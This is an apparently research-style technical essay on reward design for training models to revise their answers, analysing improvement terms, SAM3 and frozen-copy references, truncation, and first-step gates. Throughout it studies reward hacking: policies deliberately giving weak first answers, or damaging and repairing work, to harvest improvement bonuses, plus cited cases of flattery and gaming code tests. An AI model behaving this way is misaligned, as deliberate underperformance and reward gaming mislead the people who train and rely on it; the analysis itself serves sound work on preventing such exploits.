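The final box now has to beat the better of the model's own first box and SAM3's box. Suppose SAM3's box scores 0.6. A model that goes from 0.3 to 0.9 gets 0.3, its margin over SAM3, instead of the 0.6 it gained over its own first box. A model that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 gets nothing from this term because its final box still scores below SAM3's. With this reference, the collapse disappeared and the first box kept its quality throughout training.

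The model also earns the IoU of both boxes, at equal weight, and loses r1 − r2 if the final box is worse than the first. A separate penalty applies when the model's declaration and behaviour disagree, for example when it declares that a box needs adjusting and then repeats it. This penalty doesn't prevent the exploit, because a model that draws a bad box, declares that it needs adjusting and then fixes it has acted consistently.

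### How far the protection reaches

Adding up the IoU terms gives

R = r1 + r2 + max(0, r2 − max(r1, B)) − max(0, r1 − r2)

Mehrab and colleagues double the weight of every term here, which doesn't affect the comparison. When the final box is at least as good as the first, the formula has two regimes:

- If r1 is below B, the improvement term doesn't contain r1. The first box keeps its direct payment, and its net weight is +1.
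- If r1 is above B, the improvement term subtracts r1 and cancels the direct payment. The net weight is 0, and the total is 2·r2.

A better first box therefore increases the reward only up to SAM3's level, and further improvement has no effect. A better first box also has no effect when the final box is worse than the first, because the penalty for getting worse cancels the direct reward.

The table gives the totals for a final box that scores 0.9 and a reference of 0.6, with and without each protection. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

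| IoU of first box | Reference and direct payment | Direct payment only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Used alone, the reference limits the gain from a bad first box to 0.3, compared with 0.9 under an unprotected reward. The model still gains by letting the first box's score fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and it loses nothing if the score falls further. Rewarding the first box directly, without the reference, makes its score irrelevant to the total. Only the two together make a very poor first box lower the total reward.

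Mehrab and colleagues write that under their design the policy has "no incentive" to draw poor first boxes. The formula supports this, but above the reference the policy also has no incentive to draw good first boxes, unless they help it draw the final one. A first box's score could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without any loss of reward.

The table also helps interpret the collapsed run, whose description doesn't make clear whether the first box was still rewarded directly. If it wasn't, the run belongs in the last column, where the total doubles as the first box falls from 0.9 to 0. If it was, the run belongs in the "direct payment only" column, where a worse first box gains nothing, so the collapse would need another cause, such as drift in an output that no longer affected the reward. Loss of the direct reward is the simpler explanation. It would also mean that the two runs differed in two ways,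 so the recovery might be due as much to the direct reward as to SAM3.

The reward also scores the distance between the edges of the model's box and the true ones (the L1 term) and how close the model places a point to a target point inside the object, but neither score is compared with an outside reference. For each, the improvement term is the later score minus the earlier one, with negative values set to zero. Both answers also receive these scores directly, so the first score cancels out of the total whenever the final answer is better. A deliberately bad first box would still lose IoU reward for falling below SAM3's level, which indirectly protects the L1 term. The point is less protected, since the model can misplace it inside a good box and correct it later without losing reward.

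When SAM3 finds nothing, Mehrab and colleagues set B to 0. The final box is then compared only with the model's own first box, and the first box's IoU score has no weight anywhere on the scale. These queries are likely to be hard, which also makes it difficult to tell a deliberately weak first box from a genuine failure.

### What the reflection stage gained

A frozen segmentation model, SAM2, turns each final box and point into a mask meant to cover the exact region of the image that the query names. The score is gIoU, here the average IoU between predicted and true masks, as a percentage. On the 600 test queries of InstructPart, a benchmark of object parts, the full method scored 75.56. Without the reflection stage, which consists of the criticism, the second box and the improvement term, it scored 73.98. The stage therefore added 1.58 points, but the improvement term's share is unknown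 because all three parts were removed together.

Almost none of this gain depends on revising at test time. When Mehrab and colleagues gave the fully trained model a plain prompt that asked for a single answer, it scored 75.40. They describe the stage as mainly a regularizer that shapes the model's weights during training. The untrained model scored 72.39 with a plain prompt, so the complete training procedure added about three points.

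In checkpoints saved every 50 steps, the model revised its boxes less as training went on. Early in training, it often changed its first box and improved it. In one case, it cut a cat's head and paws out of the box, leaving just the torso, which raised the IoU from 0.60 to 0.71. Later, the first and final boxes converged, and the model's criticism consistently recommended no changes. Mehrab and colleagues attribute this to better first boxes, which leave less to correct.

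The reward is a second possible explanation. Above SAM3's level, the model gets exactly the same reward for keeping a good first box as for repairing a mediocre one. Kumar and colleagues blamed this tie for models that stop revising, and their bonus removed it by rewarding repair more. The OP-HRG reward prevents the exploit partly by restoring the tie. That matters little to anyone who only wants accurate boxes, but a designer who wants a model that keeps revising would have to regard the second box as mostly wasted by the end of training.

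### Earlier copies of the policy as references

A designer without a model like SAM3 can use a copy of the policy as the reference. Several methods that reward reasoning do this. They score an answer with and without the reasoning and reward the difference, so the answer without reasoning serves as the first step. If the current policy supplies both scores, worse answers without reasoning increase the reward, as they would in VSRM.

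Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoid this with a copy frozen at the start of training. Their model reads information about a novel and writes a plan for the next chapter. The frozen copy then measures the *perplexity* of the real next chapter, a number that is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. The improvement is

I = 100 · (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

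If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the improvement is 2%. The perplexity without the plan doesn't depend on the policy, so a designer can compute it before training begins. The frozen copy adds little overhead, because the KL penalty already requires one.

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that choose among fixed options, such as approving, denying or escalating a request. A frozen copy of the starting model assigns a probability to each option before and after reading the reasoning. The reward is how much those probabilities improve, minus a penalty for very long reasoning.

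Their results include the trained model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning, which would reveal the exploit. This accuracy hardly changed, going from 72.04% to 72.10% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 79.37% to 79.44% for the 9-billion one and from 77.13% to 76.99% for the 27-billion one. Training changed every parameter of the language model, so the direct answers could have got worse, but nothing in the reward favoured that.

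A frozen copy grows out of date as the policy improves. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, therefore use a copy that follows the policy slowly. RLP brings reinforcement learning into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token, and the thought earns

log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

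The current model supplies p, and the slow copy, which is not given the thought, supplies p̄. After every update, the copy's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current model's new ones.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they chose this speed because the evolving model would drift too far from a frozen copy, while a copy that kept pace exactly would push the difference towards zero and "invite degenerate strategies". They say the lag is meant "to mitigate reward hacking", and that any spurious rise in reward will fade as the copy catches up.

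### When the reference cancels out

The way RLP calculates advantages undercuts this argument. RLP samples several thoughts for the same piece of text, 16 in the main experiments, and calculates each thought's advantage from the difference between its reward and the group's average. The slow copy's prediction is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels out. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' example, four thoughts earn −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If a weaker reference raised every reward by one, the advantages would not change.

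A frozen copy, a slowly updated one and a fully current one would therefore all produce the same updates for the same sampled thoughts. The choice of copy changes the reward curve that researchers watch during training, and a slow copy may make that curve more informative, but it can't keep the policy from learning an exploit. RLP did improve results, and the gain came from comparing thoughts with one another. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens.

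Zhuang and colleagues point out the same cancellation in their method. When every output in a group contains some reasoning, the score before reasoning is the same for all of them, so it has no effect on the relative advantages. It matters only when the group includes an output with practically no reasoning, which earns a fixed reward of zero. The score before reasoning then determines which of the other outputs earn more than that one. Suppose the frozen copy's score before reasoning is −0.30, and three outputs bring it to −0.10, −0.20 and −0.40. They earn 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so an empty output ranks third of the four. If the score before reasoning is −0.15 instead, the same three outputs earn 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25, and the empty output ranks second.

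The two-attempt task is more dangerous than rewards for reasoning because each output in a group contains its own first answer, so that answer's score, r1, differs between outputs and doesn't cancel. A score that all outputs share gives none of them an advantage, even when the current policy produced it.

Some designs rely on this without any frozen copy. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) reward the model being trained with the average probability it gives to the tokens of the correct answer after reasoning, minus the average without reasoning. In *Refine-IQA*, Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025) do much the same for a model that rates the quality of photographs. With an ordinary reward for accuracy, their model's reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing while its ratings kept improving, and they wanted to reward reasoning that helped. They give this reward only when the rating is close to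 the human one and the format is correct.

Neither reward favours worse direct answers, but training could still cause them as a side effect. That decline would change what the model learns, because both methods limit the difference between the scores with and without reasoning to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 without reasoning, and two outputs lower it to 0.2 and 0.3. Both earn zero, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. If the probability without reasoning fell to 0.1, the same outputs would earn 0.1 and 0.2, and the model could learn from the difference.

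Under a group-based method, a reference affects training only if it enters the reward in some way other than plain subtraction. OP-HRG uses SAM3's score inside a maximum, so the score determines which final boxes earn a bonus and which first boxes count.

### How strong the reference should be

The improvement term has no effect when the policy can't beat the reference. If B is higher than the score of every final box in a group, the OP-HRG reward depends only on the accuracy of both boxes, with a penalty for getting worse. SAM3 may often have been almost too strong for the policy to beat. In tests it scored 71.06 gIoU on InstructPart and 85.32 on whole objects from the Pascal dataset, while the trained OP-HRG model scored 75.56 and 87.50. These are mask scores on test images, whereas the reward used boxes on training images, but they suggest that the policy's average margin was narrow, especially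 on whole objects, the main subject of the training data.

Multiplying by the margin creates a further problem. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a planner that writes reasoning for a frozen second model, the executor, which produces the answer. They measure the executor's success rate with the reasoning, p, and without it, p0. The reward is

0.5 · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · q · (p − p0)

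where q, between 0 and 1, is a separate reward model's rating of the reasoning. If the executor always succeeds unaided, p − p0 can't be positive, and good reasoning earns no bonus however high its rating. When reasoning hurts the executor, the formula has a perverse effect. With p0 at 0.9 and p at 0.7, reasoning rated 0.9 loses 0.09 and reasoning rated 0.3 loses only 0.03, so the reward favours the lower-rated text.

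Compared with training on correctness alone, the method still raised average accuracy on mathematics from 64.7% to 69.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 71.5% to 72.3% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Even when the reference is the untrained policy itself, it can be too hard to beat at first. At the start of Gurung and Lapata's training, their 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter slightly less probable, with an average improvement of −0.06%. They therefore reward even small improvements. A plan earns 0.5 for an improvement of at least 0.05%, 0.9 for at least 1% and the full reward of 1 for at least 2%. Rewarding only improvements of at least 2% would have left most early groups with no rewarded plans and nothing to learn from.

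A weak reference leaves the improvement term active but gives little protection against deliberately weak first steps. On PascalPart, a harder test of object parts, SAM3 scored only 33.05. If B were 0.33, a first box could fall from 0.9 to 0.33 before the OP-HRG reward began to decline. Raising the reference extends the protection to more of the scale but makes the bonus rarer.

Mehrab and colleagues suggest using a fixed constant when a strong model sets too high a threshold, but they did not test it. A constant of 0.5 would protect the first box up to an overlap of 0.5 on every query, including those where SAM3 finds nothing, but it would ignore differences in difficulty. The model would never earn the bonus on a tiny part that it can locate only roughly, while on a large, obvious object the first box could lose almost half its overlap without penalty. SAM3's scores adjust to each query,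 but using them requires running a second model over the whole training set in advance.

Using the starting policy's first boxes as the reference would set a standard that matches the model's ability on each query. This would protect the first box's original quality but not any later gains. A slowly updated copy of the policy could protect those gains too, but it would also follow the policy if it got worse. At the update speed used in RLP, the starting parameters would make up only about 27% of the copy after 1,300 updates, the length of the longest OP-HRG runs. A gradual collapse of the first box could therefore lower the reference too. Storing the best first score so far for each query, and never lowering it, would prevent that.

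## Truncating negative improvements

In the run where Mehrab and colleagues saw the first box collapse, the improvement term was max(0, r2 − r1). This *truncation* makes the term zero instead of negative when the final step is worse than the first. It slightly reduces the incentive for a weak first step, but it also reduces the penalty for spoiling a right answer. In longer episodes, it creates a new exploit, in which the policy damages its work to earn reward for repairing it.

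### What truncation protects

Suppose one episode's score falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The plain difference gives the first episode −0.05 and the second +0.05, so a small slip in the revision penalizes an excellent first answer. Truncation raises the −0.05 to zero, so the first episode ties with episodes whose scores didn't change. The first episode still ranks below the second, and in a GRPO group of just these two, the advantages would be −1 and +1 with or without truncation.

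In the earlier example, the second answer is right with probability 0.9 after a right first answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Truncation raises the average reward after a right first answer from −0.1 to zero but leaves the average after a wrong one at 0.3, so the advantage of starting wrong falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the model withholds a right answer it could have given first, and its second answer is right 90% of the time whatever the first was, the advantage falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

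### What it costs

SCoRe's bonus is not truncated, and this was probably important, since most of the improvement on mathematics came from spoiling fewer right answers. Compared with repeating the first answer, correcting a wrong answer raises the second attempt's reward by 11 points, and spoiling a right one lowers it by 11. At the base model's rates of 4.6% corrected and 15.8% spoiled, revising would lower the reward by an average of 1.23 points per problem. With a truncated bonus, a correction would still gain 11 points, but a spoiled answer would lose only the 1 point from r2. The same revisions would then raise the reward by an average of 0.35 points per problem, even though they lower accuracy.

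Under the plain difference, revising is worthwhile exactly when it corrects more answers than it spoils. Truncation shifts this threshold, and a larger bonus multiplier shifts it further. At the base model's rates of correcting and spoiling answers, a truncated bonus rewards harmful revision once its multiplier exceeds about 2.4.

Truncation also rewards noise. If a second answer is equally likely to score 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower than the first, the plain difference averages zero, but the truncated difference averages 0.05. A policy can increase its average reward by making its second answers more erratic.

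### The margin reward

In *Generalists vs. Specialists*, Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for truncating. They train a language model to improve strings of symbols that stand in for proteins. The model receives a string x and writes a new one, y, and an artificial test function f scores both. Their *margin reward* is f(y) − f(x) if y scores higher than x, and zero otherwise.

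The argument starts from the policy that they want training to approach. For each starting sequence x, it should choose y with probability

π*(y | x) = exp(β·r(x, y)) / Σ exp(β·r(x, y′))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every possible output y′. This is a Boltzmann distribution. It favours outputs with high rewards but keeps some probability on the others, and a larger β concentrates it on the best.

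Now put in the plain difference, r(x, y) = f(y) − f(x). The numerator becomes exp(β·f(y)) · exp(−β·f(x)). Every term of the sum in the denominator contains the same factor exp(−β·f(x)), so the factor cancels, leaving

π*(y | x) = exp(β·f(y)) / Σ exp(β·f(y′))

The starting sequence no longer appears in the formula, so the ideal policy would give the same distribution of outputs for every input. That defeats the purpose of training a model to refine its input. A frozen reference score cancels out of GRPO's advantages for the same reason.

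Truncation prevents the cancellation because it changes the reward only for outputs that score below x. Suppose the three possible sequences score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and β is 5. Under the plain difference, the ideal policy chooses them with probabilities of 3%, 12% and 86%, whichever sequence it starts from. Under the margin reward, the probabilities are the same when it starts from the worst sequence, but they are 11%, 11% and 79% when it starts from the middle one.

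Truncation introduces an odd dependence on x. Starting from a better sequence makes the worst output more likely, because the reward treats an output much worse than x the same as one that only matches it. Among outputs that beat x, the relative probabilities still depend only on f(y), so the reward does not favour small edits over complete rewrites. The training pairs do more to keep refinement local, because Chen and colleagues match each sequence with better-scoring ones that differ from it in only a limited share of positions. The margin in such a pair is always positive, so truncation does not affect it.

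### When the policy also writes the starting point

In the margin reward, x is an input. Chen and colleagues take their starting sequences from the highest-scoring ones found so far, so a policy that writes a bad sequence can't start from it later. But in the two-attempt task, the policy writes x as its first answer.

The same three sequences show what changes. Suppose the policy chooses both a first and a second sequence, and the Boltzmann formula applies to the pair. The factor exp(−β·f(x)) no longer cancels, because different pairs have different first sequences. The ideal policy then chooses its first sequence with these probabilities:

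| Score of first sequence | Plain difference | Truncated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 6% |

Truncation barely discourages a weak first step because it keeps the positive margins, and a low start leaves the most room for them. OP-HRG's first box collapsed, as one would expect from this calculation.

### Damage and repair

Over several steps, plain differences add up to the last score minus the first, but truncated differences can add up to more. Suppose an episode's answers score 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7. The plain differences are −0.4, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which add up to 0.1. Truncation replaces both losses with zero, so the total becomes 1.0, while going straight from 0.6 to 0.7 would have earned 0.1.

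The general rule is

sum of gains = (last score − first score) + sum of drops

In the example, the drops total 0.9, which accounts for the difference between 0.1 and 1.0. Truncation therefore rewards the policy for every point of damage it later repairs, and each further round of damage and repair adds another 0.5.

The policy learns this cycle only if the damaging step gets some of the credit for the repair, as it does under plain GRPO. If each step received only its own immediate reward, as in SCoRe, the damaging step would earn zero from the truncated term, so that term would not reinforce it.

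The best-known case of a rewarded cycle is the simulated cyclist in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Its reward in effect included a truncated improvement term, so on each lap it gained reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away from it.

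Klassen's slides on the work of Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a row, with the goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can keep going back and forth forever, gaining 1 from each round trip. Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

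Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this sort to extra rewards that are not differences in potential, and truncated improvements are rewards of this kind. Without discounting, differences in potential sum to zero around any loop that returns to its starting state, while truncated improvements sum to a positive number whenever the score changes along the way.

### Charging for drops

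The obvious repair is to restore a penalty for getting worse. But a penalty equal to the full drop undoes the truncation, because gains minus drops equals the plain difference, r2 − r1, which punishes a good first answer followed by a slightly worse one. OP-HRG combines a truncated gain with a full drop penalty, and their sum differs from r2 − r1 only because the gain includes SAM3's score.

A designer can also weight the two unequally. If gains count once and drops count d times, the total is

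(last score − first score) + (1 − d) · (sum of drops)

A cycle gains reward when d is below 1, breaks even at 1 and loses reward above 1. A penalty of half the drop (d = 0.5) therefore reduces the gain from a cycle but doesn't eliminate it.

Setting d above 1 stops cycles but increases the incentive to give a wrong first answer deliberately. Only a right first answer can get worse, so the heavier penalty falls on good starts. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the advantage of starting wrong rises from 0.4 at d = 1 to 0.5 at d = 2.

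### Paying only for a new best score

Another fix compares each answer with the best one so far instead of the latest. The policy receives a reward only when an answer beats that best, and the reward equals the margin. If the policy makes its answer worse and then restores it, the restoration earns no reward. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of comparison is usual in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate, using few trials.

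The gains from new record scores add up to the best score minus the first score. Cycles of damage and repair therefore earn no extra reward, but a lower first score still increases the total when the best score is the same. The table compares the rewards on three episodes: a small direct improvement, the damage-and-repair cycle, and a low start.

| Reward | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.7 |
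|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Truncated difference | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gains minus half the drops | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Gains minus twice the drops | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| New best scores only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last column never changes because all of these rules apply only after the first answer, and an episode that starts low and then only improves doesn't trigger any of them.

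Rewarding new best scores still lets the policy finish with a bad answer. If successive answers score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the policy earns the full reward of 0.3 for improving from 0.6 to 0.9, although the user receives the last answer. This reward suits systems that can recognise and return their best answer. A model without a checker at test time also needs a reward for its final answer.

### ReflexiCoder's rules for every kind of change

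The most elaborate attempt to write separate rules for gains, drops and standing still comes from Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, reflect on it and rewrite it, for up to five programs in one output. During training, automated tests score each program from 0 to 1. Each rewrite then earns or loses points according to what happened to the score:

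- A gain of Δ earns tanh(Δ/0.1), a curve that rises steeply and levels off at 1. A gain of 0.1 earns 0.76, and a gain of 0.3 earns almost the full point.
- A drop loses the same amount that an equal gain would earn.
- An unchanged score below the maximum loses 1.
- An unchanged score at the maximum earns 0.05.

The improvement signal is a weighted average of these points, with later rewrites counting somewhat more. The policy also receives a reward if the last program passes every test. An efficiency term adds 1/n for a fully correct result after n reflections, plus the last score minus the first, divided by n − 1 (or by 1 if there was only one reflection). This second part is an ordinary, untruncated improvement term.

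Jiang and colleagues write that the highest rewards go to episodes in which the first program is already correct and needs only a brief polish. Their published formula and constants give a different ranking of total rewards, which include the one point that every correctly formatted output earns.

| Programs in order | Total reward |
|---|---|
| wrong, right | 3.75 |
| right, right | 2.51 |
| right, wrong, right | 2.02 |
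| right, right, right | 2.01 |
| wrong, wrong | 0.75 |
| right, wrong | −0.25 |

The rules handle damage and repair fairly well, since breaking a correct program and then fixing it earns less than leaving it correct in a single reflection. This is mainly because the efficiency term gives a correct result half as much reward after two reflections as after one. Without that term, right-wrong-right would earn 1.52 and right-right 1.51, because the later repair is weighted more heavily than the earlier damage.

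A weak first step is still rewarded, because failing and then passing scores 1.24 more than passing twice. Of that, 1.00 comes from the efficiency term, which also discourages cycles. Training uses GRPO with one score per episode, so the first program is credited with the whole episode's reward. If the model never breaks a correct program, starting with a wrong one increases the expected reward once the model can repair more than about 59% of wrong programs. A model that struggles to repair its unintended mistakes would fall short of that rate, but one that could already write a correct program and deliberately submitted a wrong one would exceed it.

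It is unclear whether the model learned this exploit in training. Its accuracy with a single answer rose on all seven benchmarks, including from 37.75% to 52.21% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. But Jiang and colleagues measured this without the reflection prompt, and they don't report how often the first program was correct with it. With the prompt, the model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems. The prompt's instructions are to reflect again after fixing a bug and to stop after only optimising the program. If the model followed them, a single reflection suggests that it treated its first program as correct, which is evidence against the exploit. But a single reflection also earns the highest reward when the first program is wrong, so the exploit could produce the same pattern.

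The ablations, in which the model was retrained with one part of the reward removed, are inconclusive about weak first steps. Without the improvement signal, single-answer accuracy fell by 13.0 points on LiveCodeBench, 3.2 on CodeForces, 1.2 on HumanEval and 0.3 on BigCodeBench. The smaller differences may be noise, because scores also moved by 0.1 to 1.8 points after the removal of a penalty that starts only after the fifth reflection, which a model limited to five programs should never reach. The large drop on LiveCodeBench suggests that the improvement signal helped the model learn to program. It isn't evidence about weak first steps, because the efficiency term still rewarded improvement in that run.

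To remove the reward for failing first, one could drop the last-minus-first piece from the efficiency term and raise the reward for staying at the maximum from 0.05 to 1. Repairing a broken program (wrong-right) and keeping a correct one (right-right) would then both earn 2.75. But this tie would also remove the extra reward for learning to repair.

### Where truncation fits

Truncation works best in episodes with a single revision, where it avoids penalizing a small slip after a good first answer and the model has no chance to repeatedly damage and repair its work. The final answer still needs a direct reward large enough, relative to the bonus, to discourage spoiling a right answer. In longer episodes, comparing each answer with the best so far avoids penalizing small slips without rewarding repairs to deliberate damage. Neither version prevents a deliberately weak first answer. That requires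 an outside reference, a direct reward for the first answer, or a minimum score it must reach before any improvement counts.

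## Gates on the quality of the first step

A *first-step gate* either withholds the improvement term unless the first step is good enough or scales the term by the first step's quality. Without a gate, a truncated improvement term can give the highest reward to a first step that scores zero. A gate raises the first-step score that maximizes reward, though usually not to the level of the best first step the policy can produce.

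### Hard and smooth gates

A hard gate has a threshold, written τ:

bonus = max(0, r2 − r1) if r1 ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

A smooth gate multiplies the improvement by a function g that grows with the first score. The simplest choice is the first score itself:

bonus = g(r1) · max(0, r2 − r1), with g(r1) = r1

In pseudocode:

```
def hard_gate(r1, r2, threshold):
    if r1 < threshold:
        return 0
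    return max(0, r2 - r1)

def smooth_gate(r1, r2):
    return r1 * max(0, r2 - r1)
```

With a threshold of 0.5, an episode that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.3 under the hard gate and 0.18 under the smooth one. An episode that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 earns nothing under the hard gate and 0.08 under the smooth one, compared with 0.8 without a gate.

Both versions truncate the improvement. Without truncation, getting worse would reduce the reward only if the first step was above the threshold, so a policy could avoid the penalty by starting badly.

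### Where the best policy ends up

The results in this part and the next are derived from the formulas, not measured. They assume that the final step scores 0.9 regardless of the first step, and that the training algorithm credits the whole reward to both steps, as plain GRPO does.

Under the hard gate, the bonus is 0.9 − r1 when r1 is at or above the threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the bonus peaks at 0.4, when r1 is exactly 0.5. A policy therefore increases its bonus by moving r1 to 0.5, whether down from 0.8 or up from 0.3, and it settles there.

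Under the smooth gate, the bonus is r1·(0.9 − r1). Its slope, 0.9 − 2·r1, is positive below 0.45 and negative above it, so the bonus is largest when the first score is 0.45, half the final score. It reaches a maximum of about 0.20 there.

A steeper gate raises the first score that earns the largest bonus. If the gate g is r1 to the power k, that first score is k/(k + 1) of the final score. For a final score of 0.9, it is 0.6 when k = 2 and 0.72 when k = 4. But the largest possible bonus shrinks from 0.20 when k = 1 to 0.11 when k = 2 and 0.05 when k = 4, so the other terms of the reward increasingly outweigh it.

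A real policy can't hit a threshold exactly. Suppose its first score lands 0.1 above or below its usual level with equal probability. A policy centred on 0.5 misses the gate half the time and earns an average reward of 0.15, while one centred on 0.6 always clears the gate and earns an average of 0.3. Variation in the first step therefore keeps the policy somewhat above a hard threshold, and the margin shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent.

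If the second score depends on the first, the earlier break-even condition still applies above a hard gate, because r1 has the same negative weight there as without a gate. The gate limits how far r1 can usefully fall, but above the gate it doesn't change whether lowering r1 increases the total reward.

### Adding direct pay for the first step

Now let the reward also include w·r1, a direct payment for the first step. Above the hard gate, the total is

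w·r1 + (0.9 − r1) = 0.9 + (w − 1)·r1

With a weight of 1, r1 cancels out, so all first scores from 0.5 to 0.9 give the same total reward. With a larger weight, the total rises with r1, so the policy does best by taking its first step without deliberately weakening it, for a score of 0.9. With a smaller weight, the policy still does best with a first score at the threshold.

Under the smooth gate, the total reward is highest at r1 = (w + 0.9)/2, where w is the weight. With a weight of 0.5, the peak is at r1 = 0.7. With a weight of 0.9 or more, the peak is at 0.9 or higher, so a weight of 1 makes the honest first step the best choice.

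| First score | Improvement only, no gate | Hard gate at 0.5 | Smooth gate | Hard gate plus r1 | Hard gate plus 1.5·r1 | Smooth gate plus r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
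| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.90 |

Without a gate, a direct payment of weight 1 would give a total of 0.9 at every first score in the table. The hard gate reduces the reward for scores below the threshold.

### Right-or-wrong scores

First-step gates work only with graded scores. If an answer can score only 0 or 1, a wrong first answer fails the gate and a right one leaves no room for improvement, so the bonus is zero in every episode. Adding such a gate to SCoRe would cancel the bonus for correcting a wrong answer, which is what the bonus was meant to reward. Gates suit tasks such as drawing boxes or writing code with many unit tests, where a first attempt can be decent and still be improved.

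Under GRPO, applying the gate to a whole group of samples doesn't keep first answers accurate. Suppose the reward gives a bonus for corrections only on questions where at least half of the group's first answers are right. When a group passes the gate, episodes that correct a wrong first answer get a higher reward than the rest of the group, so wrong first answers become more likely. When a group fails, every bonus is zero and nothing pushes the policy back. First-answer accuracy would drift down until most groups failed the gate. To improve the first step, a gate has to treat episodes within the same group differently.

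### Choosing the threshold

A single fixed threshold, like a constant outside reference, is too lenient on easy prompts and too strict on hard ones.

The designer can instead set a threshold for each prompt by sampling the base model's first step several times and averaging the scores. If the base model's first boxes average 0.8 for a whole mug and 0.3 for its handle, those become the thresholds. Roughly half of the base model's first steps score below its average, so the gate is closed about half the time at the start of training. Setting the threshold at 80% of the average, or 0.64 and 0.24, opens the gate more often but lets the policy's first-step scores fall by a fifth.

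The designer has to store these averages before training, because a threshold set at 90% of the current policy's average would fall as that average fell, from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.73, and so on.

A threshold can also rise during training. A low initial threshold lets the policy earn the bonus, and because first-step scores tend to settle at the threshold, raising it pulls them up. Each increase has to be small enough that some samples in each group already meet the new threshold. If first-step scores range from 0.45 to 0.55, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would make every sample ineligible for the bonus.

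However the threshold is set, a stricter gate does more to prevent deliberately weak first steps but leaves a smaller gap between the two steps for the bonus to reward. If the first step must score at least 0.8 and the final score is 0.9, the bonus can't exceed 0.1.

*RoboStep* (2026) tests a different kind of gate, which decides when a simulated robot has finished one step of a task and can start the next. Making the gate accept 30% of unfinished steps cut success from 94.0% to 21.8%, while making it reject 30% of finished steps cut success only to 66.0%. The difference arises because the robot can try again after a wrong rejection but cannot go back after a wrong acceptance. That reason for favouring a strict gate barely applies to first answers in a two-attempt episode, where a bad answer that the gate accepts earns one undeserved bonus and a good one that it rejects cannot be retried.

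A gate that targets cheating directly can also be too strict. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a second model, the Auditor, to identify responses that exploit the reward, then cuts their reward with a gate. Making the cut more severe improved both alignment and usefulness up to a point. Beyond that, it still reduced exploits but also suppressed genuine behaviour. The best severity was 2 for flattery and excessive length, and 3 for gaming code tests. With these settings, genuine responses kept 78–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%.

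A first-step gate can't separate deliberately weak first steps from honest failures very well, because it uses only the first step's score, r1, which can be exactly the same for both.

### When the gate stays shut

On hard tasks, first steps often fail even when they aren't deliberately weak, so the gate withholds the bonus where revision could help most. If 2% of a policy's first steps reach the threshold, 72% of groups of 16 contain none that do, and the improvement term provides no training signal for those groups. Only 4% of groups contain two or more, the minimum for comparing one rewarded improvement with another.

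A smooth gate still rewards improvement whenever the first step scores above zero, but the reward is tiny on hard tasks. Improving from 0.05 to 0.15, for example, gives a reward of 0.005. If this were the whole reward, GRPO would restore its scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If it were added to a direct reward for r2, it would hardly affect the ranking of the samples.

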